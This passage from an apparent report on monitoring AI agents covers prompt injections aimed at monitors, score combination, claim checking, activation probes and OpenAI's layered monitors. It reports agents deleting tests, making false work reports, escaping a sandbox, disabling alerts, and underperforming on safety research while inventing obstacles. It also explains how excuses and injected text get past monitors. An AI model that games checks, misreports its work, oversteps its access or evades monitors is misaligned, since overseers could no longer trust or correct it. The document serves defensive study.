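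In that stage, a small language model with 4 billion parameters receives the excerpt, a summary of the user's task, the agent's action and a list of rules. The rules describe what counts as an injection and what doesn't. For example, an instruction the agent needs to follow to complete the task doesn't count. The model writes a short explanation, answers yes or no to whether there is an injection, and quotes the injected text if the answer is yes. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, half with injections, and rewarded it for both detecting an injection and quoting the right passage.

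On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools, injections succeeded 22% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with AgentWatcher. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 73% to 71%. On WASP, which tests web agents, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 31% to 2% with no loss on ordinary tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, reduced attack success on WASP to 13%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 8%.

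Most of this protection seems to come from giving a model explicit rules. Attack success on AgentDojo was still at most 1% when Wang and colleagues skipped the attention stage and let the detector read everything, and at most 2% when they skipped the training. The attention stage helped more on one dataset of long code files, where it reduced the success of a simple attack from 10% to 3%.

False alarms remain a problem when ordinary text contains requests. In one test, the user wanted a pencil set, and the detector flagged a harmless email that requested a different purchase and supplied account details. That request was unrelated to the user's task, and the detector could not easily distinguish it from an injected instruction. Each check also takes about eight seconds on a high-end processor, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the detector only before risky actions.

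AgentWatcher would need a change to protect a monitor. It searches for text that influenced the agent, but an injection addressed to a monitor may have no influence on the agent at all, so the attention stage could discard it. An operator could instead trace the monitor's verdict back to the text that influenced it, or skip the attention stage and accept the extra computation. AgentWatcher's results on agents don't show how well either version would work.

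A detector that is a language model also reads the injected text, so an injection can include instructions for the detector too. Wang and colleagues tried several such injections on the code dataset, and between 3% and 9% succeeded. They attribute the low success rate to the delimiters around the untrusted text, but Li and colleagues found that delimiters alone did not protect judges. The detector's rules and training may explain the difference. A defence that resists a fixed set of injections may still fail against injections that an attacker adapts to it.

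### Fixed output formats

An operator can restrict a monitor's answer to a fixed form, such as a choice between "allow" and "deny" with a one-sentence reason. If the software acts only on the choice, an injected instruction can't make the monitor send a message or start some other action. At worst, it causes a wrong choice or no readable choice.

A fixed format gives no protection against a dictated verdict, because the verdict an attacker wants is always one of the permitted answers. A monitor may also fail to follow the format. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) collected 195,880 decisions from eight models asked for a short answer in a fixed format. Of these, 1,398 (0.7%) were unreadable, although nobody was attacking the monitors. The study excluded them from its results, but an operator has to decide what happens to the agent's action when the monitor's answer is unreadable.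 Software can prevent most of these failures by allowing the model to generate only valid answers. For the rest, blocking the action or asking the monitor again is safer than letting the action through.

### Keeping outside text away from the decision

The defences with the strongest guarantees work even when the model fails to recognise an injection. One is to keep outside text away from the component that makes a decision, so that the text can't redirect it. Another is to have a program block forbidden actions, whatever the model outputs.

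CaMeL, which Wang and colleagues describe, is one such architecture for agents. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request without seeing outside text, and a program then checks that data flows only where the policy allows. For example, the policy can require that an email's recipient come from the user. Wang and colleagues object that this rule would not stop an injection that keeps the right recipient but adds a fraudulent advertisement to the message. They also argue that the privileged model can't handle open-ended tasks whose instructions come from outside text, because it plans without seeing that text.

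The second objection mostly doesn't apply to a monitor, because it has no reason to follow instructions in the trajectory. But the monitor still needs evidence, and much of that evidence is text from outside sources. Syed and colleagues describe the same difficulty with processing outside data in a separate context, which is effective but makes the system more complex and less able to combine information from different sources.

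### Five ways to choose what a monitor reads

ScopeJudge measures how much accuracy a monitor loses when it reads less. Caldwell and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode studied agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. A client permits such an agent to attack only some systems, so the same command can be legitimate on one target and a crime on another. The monitor, which the paper calls a judge, allows or rejects each tool call before it runs.

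Caldwell and colleagues built tasks in which the easiest route to the goal went outside the permitted scope. They collected 100 trajectories with 4,897 tool calls, and five professional security testers labelled every call. By majority vote, the testers judged 7.7% of the calls to be violations. They did not always agree. When the researchers scored each tester against the majority of the others, the average F1 score was 0.78.

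Eight models then acted as monitors and were shown five different selections of the trajectory. Every selection included a general policy and the proposed call. The table shows the results for GLM-5.2, an open model with the highest F1 score of the eight.

| The monitor also reads | How outside text can reach it | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Copied into the proposed call | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | $0.79 |
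| User's request | Copied into the proposed call | 0.403 | 0.788 | 0.533 | $1.38 |
| Request and earlier calls | Copied into any call | 0.501 | 0.872 | 0.637 | $3.22 |
| Request, earlier calls and summaries of tool results | Through the summaries, or copied into any call | 0.507 | 0.863 | 0.639 | $4.81 |
| Full trajectory | Directly, and through the agent's reasoning | 0.529 | 0.862 | 0.656 | $6.01 |

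Seven of the eight monitors caught almost nothing when given only the general policy, because the limits of each job were in the user's request. Adding the request raised recall to between 0.60 and 0.94, depending on the model. This was the most useful addition, and because the request came from the user, it gave outsiders no new way to get text to the monitor.

Tool results and reasoning added far less. For GLM-5.2, using the full trajectory instead of just the request and earlier calls nearly doubled the cost and slightly lowered recall. Over the whole dataset, it led to roughly 34 fewer false alarms and four more misses. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, so differences this small may not be real.

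Several other models missed many more violations as monitors when they had more context. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% of violations when it read the request and the proposed call, but 84% when it read the full trajectory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% to 44%, though it also raised fewer false alarms. The agent's reasoning can't explain most of Sonnet's drop, because Sonnet caught only 43% when it read just the request and the calls. A call may look more like a natural next step once the monitor has seen the calls before it.

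Summaries were a poor compromise because they cost more than the earlier calls alone and rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost. For Qwen3.6-35B, they cost more than the full trajectory, although they gave that model its best F1 score. Summaries also give an injection two chances to work, since it can affect the model that writes the summary or be copied into the summary and affect the monitor.

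Caldwell and colleagues recommend using GLM-5.2 as the monitor and giving it the request and earlier calls when cost matters. When a single violation would be unacceptable, they recommend using Claude Opus 4.8 and giving it only the request, although more than 60% of its alerts were false alarms. Neither setup gives the monitor tool results or reasoning. Following this advice therefore reduces the monitor's exposure to injections without giving up the accuracy the researchers were aiming for.

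The experiment measured cost and accuracy but did not test the monitors against injections, so the differences in exposure are inferred from what each monitor could read. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how much the fuller inputs can safely help. Even the smallest input can carry an injection, because the agent writes the proposed call and can copy outside text into it.

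The balance could also differ for other kinds of misconduct. A command aimed at a forbidden system often reveals the violation by itself, while cheating on a programming task may be visible only in the files. In the deleted-test example, a monitor that read only the request and the tool calls would see the deletion without reading the injected file. However, it could not check whether one of the remaining tests duplicated the deleted one.

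## Checking the reasoning against other evidence

An agent's reasoning can expose misconduct that its actions don't reveal, but its admissions are much better evidence than its excuses. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and edit other agents, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. An operator can use this difference to design a monitor that lets reasoning raise suspicion but requires other evidence to remove it.

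### Separate scores for actions and reasoning

The simplest such design uses one monitor to score the actions without access to the reasoning and another to score the reasoning, and a program combines the scores. *CoT Red-Handed*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, reported that misleading rationalisations can deceive monitors that read the reasoning, and proposed taking a weighted average of separate scores for reasoning and actions.

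How much an excuse affects the result depends on how the program combines the scores. Suppose an agent's actions score 0.9 and its reasoning, which contains a good excuse, scores 0.2. The average is 0.55 and the maximum is 0.9. With an alert threshold of 0.6, the operator would get an alert only if the program used the maximum.

| Run | Actions | Reasoning | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
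| Misconduct with a good excuse | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Harmless-looking action with an open admission | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Mild doubts about both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The average score for the excused misconduct is nearly the same as for the run with mild doubts. Giving more weight to the actions helps, since a weight of 0.8 would raise the misconduct's score to 0.76. But as long as the reasoning has any weight, a reassuring text lowers the average. Using the maximum avoids this, because it is never lower than the action score.

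In the constructed example, even averaging separate scores for the actions and the reasoning would have caught the deleted test. A monitor that read everything together returned 0.1, below that operator's alert threshold of 0.3. Separate scores of 0.8 for the actions and 0.1 for the reasoning average 0.45, which is above the threshold. In a less obvious case, the excuse could still bring the average below the threshold. If the actions scored 0.45, the average would be 0.275 and the run would pass, although the action score alone would have triggered an alert.

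Taking the maximum, or alerting when either monitor does, costs more false alarms. If two independent monitors each flag 2% of acceptable runs, the share that at least one of them flags is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)² = 0.0396, or 3.96%

For 9,900 acceptable runs, that means about 392 false alarms instead of 198. This is close to the worst case of 4%, in which the monitors never flag the same run. To keep the combined rate at 2%, the operator would need to limit each independent monitor to about 1%, which would cause more misses.

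The two scores also need a common scale. If one monitor rarely scores above 0.3 while the other gives 0.5 to ordinary work, the maximum of the two will mostly reflect the second monitor. Using runs with no misbehavior to set a separate threshold for each monitor avoids this.

Taking the maximum also prevents a true explanation from lowering the score of an agent that did nothing wrong. If the deleted test really had been a duplicate, the action score would still be 0.8. Honest reasoning is often useful in such cases, and most of the judges Khalifa and colleagues tested became less accurate without it. An operator can keep some of this benefit by letting an explanation lower the score only after independent evidence confirms it.

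### Turning the reasoning into claims

To check an explanation, a monitor can break it into separate claims and look for evidence on each one in file changes, test results, logs or the user's request. It then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. In the example of the deleted test, the agent stated two claims and implied two more.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything passes | Test log | True, but only of the tests that remain |
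| Another test covers the same behaviour | Test log and file changes | False |
| The user's request allowed the deletion | The request | Unsupported, since the user asked for a fix |
| The agent deleted the test to tidy up | None | Unresolved |

The monitor can tell that the claim about a duplicate test is false without searching the repository. The file changes show that the agent never corrected the faulty code, so a true duplicate of the failing test would fail too. If the log confirms the agent's report that all the remaining tests pass, none of them checks the same behaviour.

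Logs can't establish whether the agent is telling the truth about its intent. It might have mistaken a test with a similar name for a duplicate, and honestly but wrongly called it one. It might also have deleted a real duplicate only to get a passing result, in which case all its factual claims would be true. The agent's reasoning is evidence of its motive, but the monitor has no separate record of motives to check it against.

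In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where cheating was easy, for example by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in five or six runs (the paper's text and table differ), but its solution was correct each time. The researchers think training had taught it to clean up its own test files. A monitor that treated every deletion as cheating would misjudge these runs, but it could catch the mistake by running the solution against a saved copy of the tests.

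Tests are imperfect evidence too. Gabor and colleagues kept up to ten tests per problem hidden from the agents to catch code that worked only on the visible ones. In three cases, Claude Code wrote an incomplete solution that passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. A few legitimate solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual input.

GPT-5 did better as a judge when it read only the problem and the final code, without the agent's reasoning. On the problems with clear rules, it raised one false alarm and missed none of the cheating that the researchers had confirmed. But they had confirmed only about a dozen cases, and they did not review most of the solutions that passed the automated checks. A judge that reads only the final code would also miss a deleted test, so an operator would still need to check the file changes.

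An operator can make many decisions without knowing the agent's intent. If the rules require the original tests to pass and forbid the agent from removing any without permission, the deletion is a violation whatever the motive. Intent matters more afterwards, when a developer has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or has learned to cheat.

### How often the claims fail

Claim checking would find many claims to correct in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports that agents had written for developers in real sessions. In one session, the agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment.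 The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

Some false claims are easy to check if the operator keeps the right log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading, either because the agent claimed a complete review or because it didn't disclose the gap. A list of the files the agent opened would reveal the problem in either case. In a case from *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on two example tasks, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A program could detect this by comparing the final file with those versions.

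A log entry can mislead, because it may show that a step finished without showing that it worked. *AgentSWE* also compared what the edited agents claimed during their work with logs, the state of the system and output files, and found contradictions in 13 of 33 runs that delivered a result. One agent said it had applied a change exactly once. The log contained a completed entry, but the change had never reached the local workspace and a file was still missing.

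To automate such checks, Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It extracts the checkable claims from a report, compares each with the earlier record and returns a judgment with the relevant evidence. Its instructions describe common kinds of false claim, such as overstated success or a test result that applies to a different version of the code. On 419 reports, its F1 scores for sound and unsound reports averaged 93.06% (macro-F1).

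Astra scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It had the same reports and could search the same records, so most of the gain probably came from telling it what to look for. The test covers agents' reports to users rather than their reasoning, and the unfaithful claims are mostly ordinary overstatement rather than deliberate deception.

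The researchers also examined a separate collection of 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. Even with the full record, they could not classify 56 of these claims (14%) because the records did not show the state of the work. A monitor needs a rule for such claims. If the reasoning can't remove suspicion by itself, an unresolved claim should leave the action score unchanged.

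### Judges that inspect the result

A monitor can settle more claims if it can inspect the agent's files or the system the agent changed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured the benefit on 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs, which covered web research, files and databases, and office software. In web research, the judge could search for sources itself. For the other tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then explore with tools.

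| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

The gain depended on how much the record left out. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks. More reasoning did not reliably help, as GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at its medium reasoning setting and 73.8 at its high one. Letting DeepSeek take more steps to gather evidence did help. A weak judge with tools did not always beat a strong one without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools at its low reasoning setting.

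A fixed program can be more accurate than a language-model judge when the operator knows exactly what to check. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such a judge with a program that inspects the final state of the software. Of 120 tasks, the program agreed with people's verdicts on 113, while the judge agreed with them on 95. The judge chose which steps to examine after reading the agent's reasoning and actions, so a misleading account could also direct it to the wrong evidence.

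The gap was much smaller for individual requirements, where the program agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Small error rates add up when a verdict depends on several checks. If errors are independent, a judge that is right 92.2% of the time on each of three requirements will get all three right only 78% of the time. A monitor that checks ten claims in every explanation would have the same problem. But someone has to write the program for each kind of task, whereas a language model can devise a check for a claim nobody anticipated.

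### A verifier that withholds the agent's account

A judge with tools can still check the wrong thing if the agent's explanation influences the judge's understanding of the task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work among several language-model roles and giving each only some of the information.

One role turns the agent's work into a set of claims before checking begins. Another writes the requirements for the final result using only the user's task and basic information about the starting files. It never sees the agent's account, so the agent can't persuade it that passing the supplied tests is enough. A critic then looks for missing requirements and for requirements that correct work would fail. Other roles propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the outcome.

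An ordinary program, not a language model, calculates the verdict from the reviewed evidence. If the only support for the final result comes from the record of the run, the verdict is "unverified", because at least one check has to examine the delivered work itself. A check that crashes or can't run doesn't count in the agent's favour. A false step in the agent's argument doesn't automatically mean the result fails, since the result might still meet the requirements.

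Sun and colleagues tested whether the verifier could choose the best of five recorded runs on command-line tasks. In 36 of the 89 tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed. The verifier chose a successful run in 30 of these, while a judge that used the same model but read only the transcript did so in 24. The transcript judge's published result, obtained with a different model and scoring method, corresponds to about 28. The scoring probably favoured the verifier, because a task counted as solved if a successful run tied for first place, and ties are more likely among the verifier's few fixed verdicts than among fine-grained scores.

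The verifier's six errors came from three causes. In two tasks, it accepted a failed run because it relied on evidence the agent had left behind. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful run. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check, such as one that needed a separate image model. Separating the roles doesn't fix any of these. Because an agent can alter some of the evidence, the operator should keep original tests and logs where the agent can't change them.

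The verifier also found a fault in a run that the benchmark had given full marks. The task was to write a fast function that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector (a direction in which the matrix only stretches or flips a vector). The verifier tried 4,083 matrices until it found one where the function's answer failed the accuracy check stated in the task. The benchmark had tested accuracy on only one random matrix of each size.

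Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The evidence for that is mixed. The agent kept the faulty method after seeing a similar failure in its own stress test, but it might have misunderstood the result or thought the case too rare to matter. The matrix proves that the function is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the agent meant to exploit the benchmark.

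Such thorough checking is slow. When Sun and colleagues ran the verifier while an agent worked and told the agent which checks failed, it solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but total running time rose about tenfold.

### Reading the model's activations

An agent's internal activations may contain some evidence of why it acted, which claim checking doesn't establish. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether an outside hint determined its answer. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025) showed that this was possible for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a general-knowledge test. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) extended the work to three small open models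 from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and four multiple-choice datasets.

The researchers asked the model each question once without a hint, then again with a hint towards each possible answer. One type of hint attributed the answer to an expert, another presented it as the model's own earlier reply, and a third placed it in a metadata tag. The researchers labeled each case by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint.

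| Answer without hint | Hint | Answer with hint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| B | B | B | Aligned |

A monitor can recognise a resistant case from the final answer. The motivated and aligned cases are harder to tell apart, because the model gives the hinted answer in both and may write an equally sensible argument for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a keyword search to remove traces that openly mentioned an expert or metadata hint, so the remaining traces contained fewer clues for a reader.

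Their probe compares a new activation vector x with labelled examples x′. It measures similarity with the function

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

where L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M determines which directions in the activations matter most. The probe makes a prediction f(x) by adding up the similarities, with weights αᵢ fitted to the labels of the N training examples xᵢ:

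f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

It then updates M to emphasise the directions in which the prediction changes most:

M_new = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The researchers repeated these steps ten times. They trained some probes on activations from just before the model began reasoning and others on activations from the end of its reasoning.

For comparison, GPT-5-nano acted as a text monitor. It read the hinted question, the full reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, then estimated whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The probes applied after the reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases better than the monitor did, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as the monitor.

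In one example, Qwen changed its answer from A to B after a metadata hint and then argued for B without mentioning the hint. The text monitor accepted the argument, while the probe scored the case 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

Predicting motivated reasoning in advance is harder when resistant cases are included, because the model might still ignore the hint. On this task, the early probes had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Probes this accurate could help an operator decide which runs to examine more closely, but they would be a poor basis for blocking runs.

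The activations also contained the hint itself. At the end of the reasoning, another set of probes could identify the hinted option more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even though the traces did not mention it. The probes could also do this when the model had rejected the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it caused the answer.

### Limits of probes

The comparison with GPT-5-nano favoured the probes in two ways. First, GPT-5-nano is a small model that received only instructions, while the researchers trained a separate probe for every combination of model, dataset and type of hint. Three of the datasets each supplied 3,200 questions for training and tuning, or 12,800 hinted prompts if every question has four options. Second, the researchers removed the traces that mentioned a hint, which a text monitor could have caught most easily. The result shows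 that activations can contain evidence missing from the text, but it doesn't show that probes would beat a strong monitor on an agent's ordinary work.

The labels are hard to get outside such an experiment. Mirtaheri and Belkin knew what the hint was, so they could ask the question without it. An operator who sees an agent delete a test usually doesn't know which part of the context influenced it, and so doesn't know what to remove for a comparison run. Using a probe trained on planted hints on agents assumes that the same pattern appears in both settings, which these experiments did not test.

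The labels also measure only whether the answer changed when the hint appeared, which is narrower than motivated reasoning. A case with a changed answer counts as motivated even if the argument for the new answer is good. A case counts as aligned if the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, so it can still contain a poor argument written to fit the hint. A probe might separate the two groups by detecting whether the hint conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise prefer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

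Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which developers and anyone running an open model have. A company that uses a model through an online service usually receives only text. A probe trained on one model also can't simply be reused on another, because the same direction in the activations can represent something different there. A probe's score gives a reviewer no quotation or failed test to check, which makes a false alarm harder to dismiss.

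In the deleted-test example, a well-trained probe might give a high score if the agent had decided to delete the test before it wrote about a duplicate. That would give the operator reason to doubt the explanation, but they would still have to check the tests to learn whether the duplicate existed. A low score would not show that the deletion was acceptable, since an agent can sincerely believe a false claim.

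## Layered monitoring in practice

OpenAI monitors its own agents with activation probes, language models that read the agents' reasoning, and checks against logs. It described one version of this system in March 2026 and a much larger one in October. In the October version, the most thorough checks come last and mostly examine cases that a language model has already flagged. If a false justification or an injected instruction keeps that model from flagging a case, the case will usually not reach those checks.

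### The coding-agent monitor of March 2026

The March monitor watched the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, and read everything the agents had seen and done, including their reasoning and tool calls. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The system sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

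This monitor's input included the agent's justifications and any text in the files the agent had opened, so false justifications could mislead it and injected instructions could redirect it. OpenAI ran several monitors on each trajectory, including older models, which gave some protection against a justification that fooled only one model.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in five months the system processed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

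If the total was 20 million, one trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. That is about seven alerts a day, which people can easily read. At the 5% false-alarm rate that METR used in its evaluations, the same traffic would have produced about a million alerts. A monitor on real traffic therefore has to let many more doubtful cases through than a monitor in a typical experiment, and the number of alerts doesn't show how many of those cases were misconduct.

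OpenAI had one check for cases the monitor missed, which was employees' reports through other channels. The monitor flagged every interaction they had reported, as well as some they hadn't. But this is a weak test for false justifications, because an employee who believed the agent's excuse would have had no reason to report the interaction.

Some agents wrote injected instructions themselves. In one case, an automated job asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began telling its supposed user to ignore existing instructions and delete access keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, and the agent may have been repeating examples of injections from its training data. The monitor flagged the text, but the text was addressed to whoever was sending the prompts, so this is little evidence of how the monitor would handle an instruction addressed to itself. An OpenAI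 researcher has called injecting instructions into the monitor a possible strategy to look out for.

### Four layers of review

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The incident therefore did not involve a monitor being misled by false justifications or redirected by injected instructions.

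OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company extended its monitoring during a two-week pause in some of its training. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, describes the resulting system, which has four automated layers followed by a human response. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal traffic from the coding agent Codex. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version over the summer and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has closed.

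The first layer consists of activation probes. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A probe doesn't weigh arguments or follow instructions, so false justifications and injected instructions don't affect it the way they affect a language model. But OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

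Next, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which shows what the user asked for but also includes the agent's justifications and any instructions in the files or web pages the agent opened. The probes don't screen frontier reinforcement learning runs or internal Codex traffic, so this model is the first monitor to check some of OpenAI's most sensitive work.

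For that work, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free context space. A false claim in such a summary could then appear as established background in the next review.

When the reviewer flags a case, an investigating agent can read the full history, reconstruct what happened and run code in an isolated environment. In the deleted-test example, it could run the remaining tests instead of accepting the claim about a duplicate. OpenAI uses one investigator to find security incidents that need a response and another to find behaviour worth studying.

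An investigator also reads more untrusted text than the reviewer, and language models struggle to analyse long histories well. METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The analysis cost about $400,000, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident" (quoted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, Mother Jones, 2026). These were ordinary mistakes, with no sign that anything in the transcripts had been written to mislead the agents.

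For sensitive work, a final automated layer compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before it decides whether to alert a person. Nothing the agent writes in its account can change a log it can't edit, but a log doesn't always show whether an action was acceptable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. Logs could show that the alerts were off, but the user had really given the instruction, so a monitor would still have to judge whether it could reasonably cover security alerts.

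The most urgent alerts usually reach people within 15 minutes, but false alarms limit when OpenAI can page staff. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts about most other work can page them only during business hours, and alerts about internal Codex traffic can't page them at all. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

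OpenAI also monitors some customers' use of its most capable models, but doesn't routinely send those cases to its own human reviewers. The monitoring system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. This may work well for some excuses, since the owner of a repository is in a good position to know whether a test was obsolete.

### Cases the investigator never sees

OpenAI has not published detection rates for these layers, but invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose the reviewer flags 80 of every 100 bad runs, and the investigator confirms 95% of the bad runs it receives. Together they catch:

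0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, or 76%

Even a perfect investigator would raise this only to 80%, because it would never receive the other 20 runs.

| Reviewer flags | Investigator confirms | System catches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| 60% | 95% | 57% |

The last row shows what would happen if agents learned to write better excuses and the reviewer cleared another 20 bad runs. The investigator would be as accurate as before on the cases it received, so checking its work would not reveal the change. Adding another stage that can dismiss cases, such as the comparison with logs, can only lower the share caught. If that stage also confirmed 95% of the bad runs it received, the share caught would fall from 76% to about 72%.

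The investigator is good at removing false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the first monitor raised 80 genuine alerts and 495 false ones. If the investigator confirms 76 of the genuine alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones, people receive about 126 alerts instead of 575, and three in five are genuine instead of one in seven. That makes human review much more practical, but it doesn't catch the bad runs that the first monitor missed.

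### Where the random sample enters

OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass to the model reviewer. The sample therefore comes before the reviewer, and can recover only what the probes missed. If the probes flag a share p of bad runs, the share that reaches the reviewer is:

p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Suppose the probes flag 900 of 1,000 bad runs. The sample adds 5 of the other 100, so the reviewer receives 905. At the rates used above, the reviewer flags 724 and passes 181, and the investigator confirms 688 of those flagged, compared with 684 without the sample. The sample recovers none of the 181 runs that the reviewer passed, whether an excuse misled it, an injected instruction redirected it, or it made some other mistake.

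The sample is more useful for showing OpenAI what kinds of misconduct the probes miss. It is not used for frontier reinforcement learning or internal Codex traffic, which do not go through the probes.

An operator could draw a second sample from the runs that the reviewer passed and send it straight to the investigator. Choosing these runs at random would be inefficient because misconduct is rare. If 20 million runs include 1,000 bad ones and the reviewer passes 200 of those, a 5% sample of the passed runs would contain about ten bad runs among about a million. It would be more efficient to choose runs in which the actions look suspicious but the reviewer was satisfied after reading the reasoning. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the system, and these could serve the same purpose if they include runs that the reviewer passed.

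### Obstacles that did not exist

OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra, when used for real safety research, added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

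OpenAI tested the pattern by giving Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra found the tasks questionable but did not want to refuse openly.

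It isn't clear why the monitors passed these sessions. Astra's reasoning usually omitted any obvious decision to underperform, and Astra justified its poor work with invented obstacles. The monitors may have accepted the obstacles as real, or they may have treated the poor work as an ordinary failure. An investigator could have checked whether an obstacle existed, but it normally receives only sessions that the reviewer has flagged.

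Giving the reviewer more to read may not solve this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's report that Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor has the full context. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. According to OpenAI's summary, cited in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

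The choice of monitor also matters. OpenAI found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those running on its sister models Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the prompt for Sol. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the monitor that resisted bad arguments was stronger than the model that wrote them. Sol is older than Astra, so their result is little reassurance here.

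OpenAI tries not to make the problem worse through training. When a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, the company keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, so training doesn't reward the model for writing an excuse that the monitor accepts. This avoids the pressure that led the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment to hide its cheating. Some indirect pressure may remain, because OpenAI also uses the flags to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. If developers repeatedly change the training until the flags become rare, they could select for misconduct that the monitors don't recognise.

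### A replayed incident and a live one

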